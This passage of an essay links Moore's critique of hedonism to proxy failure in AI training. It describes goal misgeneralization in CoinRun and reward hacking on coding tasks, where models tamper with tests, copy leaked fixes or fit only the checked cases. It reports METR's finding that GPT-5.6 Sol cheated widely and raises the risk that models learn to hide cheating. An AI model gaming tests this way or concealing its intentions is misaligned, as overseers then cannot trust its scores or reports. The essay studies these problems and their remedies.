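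Aouad and colleagues cite other research that found the same rise and fall with methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also report that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, can reduce the harm from overoptimization.

### The coin at the end of the level

A system can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is exactly right. Maier and colleagues use the term *objective satisfaction assumption* for the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that the assumption always fails in practice, partly because training covers only a sample of the situations a system will encounter. Very different behaviors can earn the full reward in that sample.

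Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with the simple video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they later put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

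They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: in a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end always went together, so agents that headed for the coin earned no more reward than agents that headed for the end.

Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin on the way. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

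In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. They also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. At first there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the ratio was reversed, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned it nothing.

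More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. A little variety is not always enough, though. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, the agent kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area around that corner. Developers also have to know which features to separate, which was easy with CoinRun because they had put the coin at the end of the level themselves.

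### Raising the score without doing the task

The CoinRun agent had a correct reward but earned little of it on the new levels. In *reward hacking*, by contrast, a system earns a high reward without doing the task, because the reward is an imperfect test of whether the task was done. (Some writers, including Aouad and colleagues, also use the term for overoptimization in general.) More varied levels can teach an agent to look for the coin, but variety alone won't stop reward hacking if cheating still earns full reward on every new task.

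Much of the current evidence comes from programming. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build practice tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software. The AI system receives the unrepaired code and a description of the bug, and earns its reward if its version passes a set of hidden tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the bug. A system can also pass by interfering with the tests, by writing code that handles only the cases they check, or by finding the original repair. Training reinforces all of these just as it would a genuine repair.

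Developers have found such behaviour while training their own models. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), models found and copied existing solutions in training and in evaluations, including the programming test SWE-bench Verified. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same problem and warns that training can reinforce it, which raises scores without improving real performance.

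*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that character training, which is meant to instil a set of rules or values, did not prevent the openly available model gpt-oss-20b from learning to cheat. The researchers first gave the model character training, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating could earn a reward. They measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. The result covers only one fairly small model, but it suggests that developers should not rely on good character to make up for a bad reward.

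### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

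METR counted it as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task did not allow. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
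|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours (95% interval) |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours (95% interval) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

For example, the model might complete three of ten equally long tasks honestly, cheat on five and fail two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if we discard the tasks on which it cheated. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon by the first method and within it by the other two.

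The figure of 11.3 hours may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have completed some of the tasks properly if it had not cheated. The figure of 270 hours includes work the model did not do. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

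METR drew some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It would be more worried by a future model that seemed to behave much better, since such a model might have learned to avoid detection. The amount of cheating that testers detect is thus a proxy too, and training a model to lower it could make it less informative. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's *chain of thought*, its written reasoning, where it might otherwise learn to conceal its intentions. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

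### Closing loopholes and checking the results

The most direct remedy is to make cheating harder. *Maco-RL* removed the known leaked solutions and protected the test files so that changes to them could not affect the score. *MiMo-V2.6* searched for loopholes more systematically. A separate "hack agent" looked for ways to cheat in each training environment, and the developers closed the loopholes it found, repeating this until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment. They also trained the model on examples intended to discourage cheating, and found that these improved its alignment.

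A failed search for loopholes is good evidence only if the searcher is at least as resourceful as the model in training. That model may try each task many times, and it may become more capable than the hack agent as training continues. Closing loopholes also limits what a model can exploit in those environments, but does not necessarily change what it will do in an environment that nobody has checked.

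*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tries to change the model more directly, by finding a direction in its internal activity linked to reward hacking and steering the model along that direction. The researchers acknowledge that they studied one model, mainly in one set of programming environments, and had few examples. An AI judge, which they had calibrated against human labels, decided which examples counted as hacking. If the judge fails to detect some kind of cheating, the steering may not prevent it, and the results would still look good.

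Researchers could tell much more easily whether the remedy for CoinRun worked, because they always knew whether the agent had reached the coin. Programming tasks with contradictory tests also let developers detect cheating without a judge, since a model that passes such a task must have cheated. On ordinary tasks, a fall in detected cheating could mean either that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. To find out which, developers need to check the work itself, for example by having experienced programmers examine a random sample of the repairs.

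## How far proxy failure resembles the error in ethics

Programmers who inspect a sample of an AI system's repairs know what a working repair is. Moore and Sidgwick could not check pleasure against good outcomes in the same way, because they disagreed about what a good outcome is. Still, the two cases are alike in several respects.

| Moore's argument | Proxies |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | The proxy |
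| The good | The true objective |
| "Under actual conditions" | The range in which someone checked the proxy |
| The isolation test | Extreme selection for the proxy |

In both cases, ranking options by either of two quantities can give the same result for every option people have met so far, but different results once a new option is added. The familiar options therefore leave open which quantity matters, and Moore relied on that open question when he answered Sidgwick. People who use proxies usually worry more about the new option, because choosing it can do damage.

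A proxy may work only for a limited time. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, retells an example from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began planting timber trees at precise intervals. Timber production rose, and their method became the world standard for the next century. But they had eliminated the undergrowth, and with it the leaf litter and many of the birds and insects. The soil degraded, disease and storms did more damage, and the forests began to die. The decline took several generations to become visible, so a forester who judged his method by its timber might have worked all his life without seeing a problem.

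The foresters failed by their own standard, since a dying forest is a poor source of timber. Someone who valued the birds for their own sake had a different objection, which would have been equally sound if the trees had thrived. Moore's objection about pleasure is of this second kind.

The last row of the table is the loosest match. In the isolation test, we imagine everything but pleasure removed, whereas selection for pleasure removes other things only if they interfere with it. If the most pleasant lives all included friendship, selecting for pleasure would produce more friendship.

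In *Hedonism*, Moore considered whether people could separate things that normally go together. He thought it far more possible that they would some day produce intense pleasure without any consciousness of it than colour that was no particular colour. He added that his correction of the hedonists on this point would matter in practice only if people managed to produce such pleasure.

The isolation test and strong optimization both lead far from familiar cases. *Embedded Agency* warns that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, and that human judgement could not be trusted in some of the conditions that strong optimization might reach. A system that judged value exactly as a person does would therefore be untrustworthy in those conditions too. The same warning applies to the isolation test, because it relies on human judgements about things nobody has encountered.

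### A universe of pleasure

A powerful AI system that aimed to produce as much pleasure as possible might fill the universe with simple minds that feel only intense pleasure, know nothing and love nobody, because that would be the most efficient method. The result would be Moore's heaven on a larger scale, without the bodily indulgence.

Suppose the same resources could instead support ordinary lives containing 500 units of pleasure and 500 units of other goods, such as knowledge and friendship. The simple minds would have 5,000 units of pleasure and none of the other goods.

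| Way of measuring value | Ordinary lives | Minds that feel only pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist: count pleasure alone | 500 | 5,000 |
| Pluralist: add pleasure and other goods | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Pluralist: multiply pleasure by other goods | 250,000 | 0 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful here. The hedonist thinks the system has achieved the true objective. The pluralist who multiplies the goods thinks it has pursued a proxy until nothing of value was left. The pluralist who adds them thinks pleasure was an incomplete measure, but that choosing by it happened to give the better universe. So to consider this universe a catastrophe, one must reject hedonism and also think, as Moore did, that pleasure on its own is worth little however much of it there is.

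All three can agree that the system raised pleasure tenfold and eliminated the other goods. To call this a failure, we need the further premise that the loss of those goods outweighs the gain in pleasure, and no result about optimization supplies that premise. In the formal model of fragile value by Cross and colleagues, an agent's values are catastrophic relative to an assumed human value function. The pleasure-seeking agent is catastrophic if that function represents the multiplying pluralist's values, but perfectly aligned if it represents the hedonist's, in which case an agent that gave up pleasure to protect friendship would be faulty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton likewise had to decide in advance which of their networks was the "gold" one.

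Many people will recoil from such a universe, and their reaction is some evidence against hedonism. But the isolation test already provided this kind of evidence, and a hedonist can explain the reaction in the same ways. Powerful optimization makes such a universe more likely, but it does not make the reaction more reliable.

### Where the likeness fails

Engineers often know what they want, as the CoinRun researchers did, and this gives them remedies that a moral philosopher lacks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that developers can stop training before the true reward starts to fall if they know an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, a measure of how far the two differ. Stopping early can mean missing further gains in true reward.

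To use this method on pleasure, someone would have to know how far pleasure differs from the good. A hedonist says it does not differ at all and would regard stopping early as pure waste, while Moore would say it differs a great deal. They would have to settle this dispute before they could find the angle between pleasure and the good.

The contrast is one of degree, because people also dispute the objectives of AI systems. Schmer-Galunder complains that debates about alignment rarely examine two common assumptions, that quantified values capture what matters and that values are suitable targets for optimization once they are defined precisely enough. She borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a contracting eyelid, which could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. A record of the movement alone cannot show which. A system that infers values from behaviour may similarly miss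 what matters, however accurately it records what people do.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) treats clarifying human values as a research problem in its own right. It suggests estimating the quality of philosophical work by training models to predict its impact on the literature. Impact is itself a proxy for quality, since bad books can be influential. Developers of a general-purpose assistant may have to address much of what Moore and Sidgwick disputed, because the assistant's intended goal is harder to identify than that of an agent trained to find cheese in a maze.

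Moore objects to a faulty inference, which requires no selection pressure. If someone concludes that pleasure is the only good, the reasoning is equally bad whether or not anyone acts on it. Conversely, a proxy can fail without anyone mistaking it for the goal. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mentions students who raise their average grade by taking easier courses. A student who does this may know that she is learning less.

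*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* extends the idea of proxy failure to neuroscience, economics and ecology. The article opens in Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared bubonic plague paid a reward for every dead rat. They wanted fewer live rats, and surely never thought the corpses were valuable in themselves. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail has no theory of what makes a good mate.

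A mistake about the ground of goodness can also be harmless. The councillor who believed that only pleasure was good still ranked the reading room, the library and the lectures correctly. Correcting his belief would not have changed those choices, though it would have protected him when someone offered the drug.

Some ways in which proxies fail have no close counterpart in Moore's argument. Selecting the best of 100 drugs by a blood test favours lucky results, and people can game a measure, but Moore's objection would stand even if everyone measured pleasure perfectly and nobody gamed the measure. The closest match is a proxy that leaves out something valuable, as when the school inspectors counted reading and ignored music. Pluralists think hedonists make a similar mistake when they treat pleasure, which is only part of the good, as the whole of it.

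If two features necessarily belong to the same things, no amount of selection can separate them. A search for the polygon with the most angles, up to some limit, would also find the one with the most sides. A proxy tied to its objective in this way could never mislead anyone, but the philosophical question of which feature explains the other could remain.

### From happiness pills to fragile values

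Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, discussed the value of happiness before he applied the idea to optimization. In a 2007 essay, he recalled a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them.

Yudkowsky argued that happiness can result from an action without being the only reason for it. Someone who takes a painkiller to finish some writing may value the relief partly because it lets him work. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result that counts in every decision, not just the most important one. In his view, a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody enjoys it.

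This resembles Moore's principle of organic wholes, although Yudkowsky and Moore disagree about beauty. Moore valued the beautiful world he imagined even with nobody there to see it, while Yudkowsky would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them.

Yudkowsky brought optimization into the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he imagined minds that shared almost all human values but lacked one. A mind that never got bored might replay a single highly optimized experience forever. He thought this a serious possibility because most systems that maximize something would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and then repeat the best thing they had found. Another mind might want the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend, without caring whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries but lack the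 consciousness to enjoy them, though he was unsure whether this was possible. He concluded that losing just one dimension of value could make the future worthless, though not every such loss would.

Cross and colleagues credit this essay with the current use of "fragile" and discuss it alongside Goodhart's law. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. Neither of Yudkowsky's essays mentions Moore, nor do Cross and colleagues. The link to Moore's argument about criteria is an inference from the structure the two cases share.

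Yudkowsky and Moore are also arguing for different kinds of claim. Yudkowsky judges possible futures by human values, and says that our standard for improving on those values exists only in human brains. A hedonist could therefore accept that value is fragile in his sense and that people would hate a universe of bare pleasure, but reply that people value the wrong things. Moore's question about what is really good would remain open.

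In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) studies when maximizing a proxy is harmful and argues that this causes problems for applying decision theory. He starts from everyday examples, such as people who care about health but count their steps. He also notes that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what goes wrong when simplified metrics replace complex values.

Value capture could come close to Moore's error. A woman who paces her kitchen at midnight to complete 10,000 steps may have begun to treat the number as the point of walking. But she might never have inferred that steps are all that matters. She might have grown attached to them, as Mill's miser did to his coins, or she might still want health and use the number as motivation. Only a mistaken belief about what is valuable would repeat the error that Moore attributed to hedonists. The philosopher Travis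 LaCroix treats the objective functions of AI systems, the quantities that training maximizes, as proxies for what people want. Applying either idea to hedonism is again an inference, not something to attribute to Nguyen or LaCroix.

### Doubts about fragility

One of several readers who disputed *Value is Fragile* in the comments agreed that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe. But the reader pointed out that this requires a single agent with an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because agents with different goals would get in each other's way. That is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but not a reason to worry less about what a dominant agent would do.

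Another reader did not accept that endlessly repeating one excellent experience would be so bad. If that reader is right, a mind without boredom is much less dangerous. This disagreement is about what is valuable, so studying optimization will not resolve it.

A third compared two ways of writing down a 12-digit telephone number. Someone who memorizes the whole number first will probably make a mistake, but someone who writes each digit as she hears it, and can ask for corrections, probably won't. People might similarly give an AI system roughly the right values and correct it as they go. Yudkowsky's essay suggests in answer that once human values have disappeared, nothing will be left that wants to restore them. Correction is therefore a safeguard only while people are still able to correct the system.

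The argument may also prove more than its supporters want, because Carlsmith's definition covers any two slightly different value systems, including those of two people. One commenter thought that even a future shaped by human morality might horrify him, although it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips. Anyone who fears a small error in an AI system's values but trusts the values of a stranger needs to explain which differences matter.

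*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile mainly while people are still trying to define them, and reasonably robust once fully defined. If an agent maximizes the sum of a complete measure of human value and an unrelated quantity that never varies by more than one unit, it can lose at most one unit of human value. Any error with a known limit restricts the loss in the same way. Leaving out part of the human measure could do far more harm. Cross and colleagues also expect that, among proxies that pass a strict check, the most natural ones would be well aligned with humanity.

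A commenter on *On the fragility of values* objected that things can be plentiful without anyone maximizing them, as carbon dioxide is in the modern world. This is true, but a by-product is secure only while the best way of getting what people want still produces it. In the town, knowledge was a by-product of pursuing pleasure only until the council could buy the drug.

The same commenter thought that people value autonomy only as a means, so leaving it out of an AI system's ultimate goals would make no difference. Readers of *Value is Fragile* had a similar argument about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules for evaluating positions had 8,000 parts. One said that programmers could throw those parts away and recover whatever was useful from the goal of winning at chess. Another replied that if Deep Blue had enjoyed carrying out the 8,000 parts whether or not it won, they would have been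 its real goal, and losing them would have been a disaster.

Whether value is fragile depends partly on which things are means and which are ends. If knowledge, friendship and freedom are only means to happiness, an AI system that aims at happiness can rediscover them when they are useful, and loses nothing of value when they are not. If they are ends, it may never have a reason to bring them back. A hedonist has only one end to protect, but she still has to define it correctly, because a system with a slightly wrong definition of pleasure might fill the universe with something she does not value.
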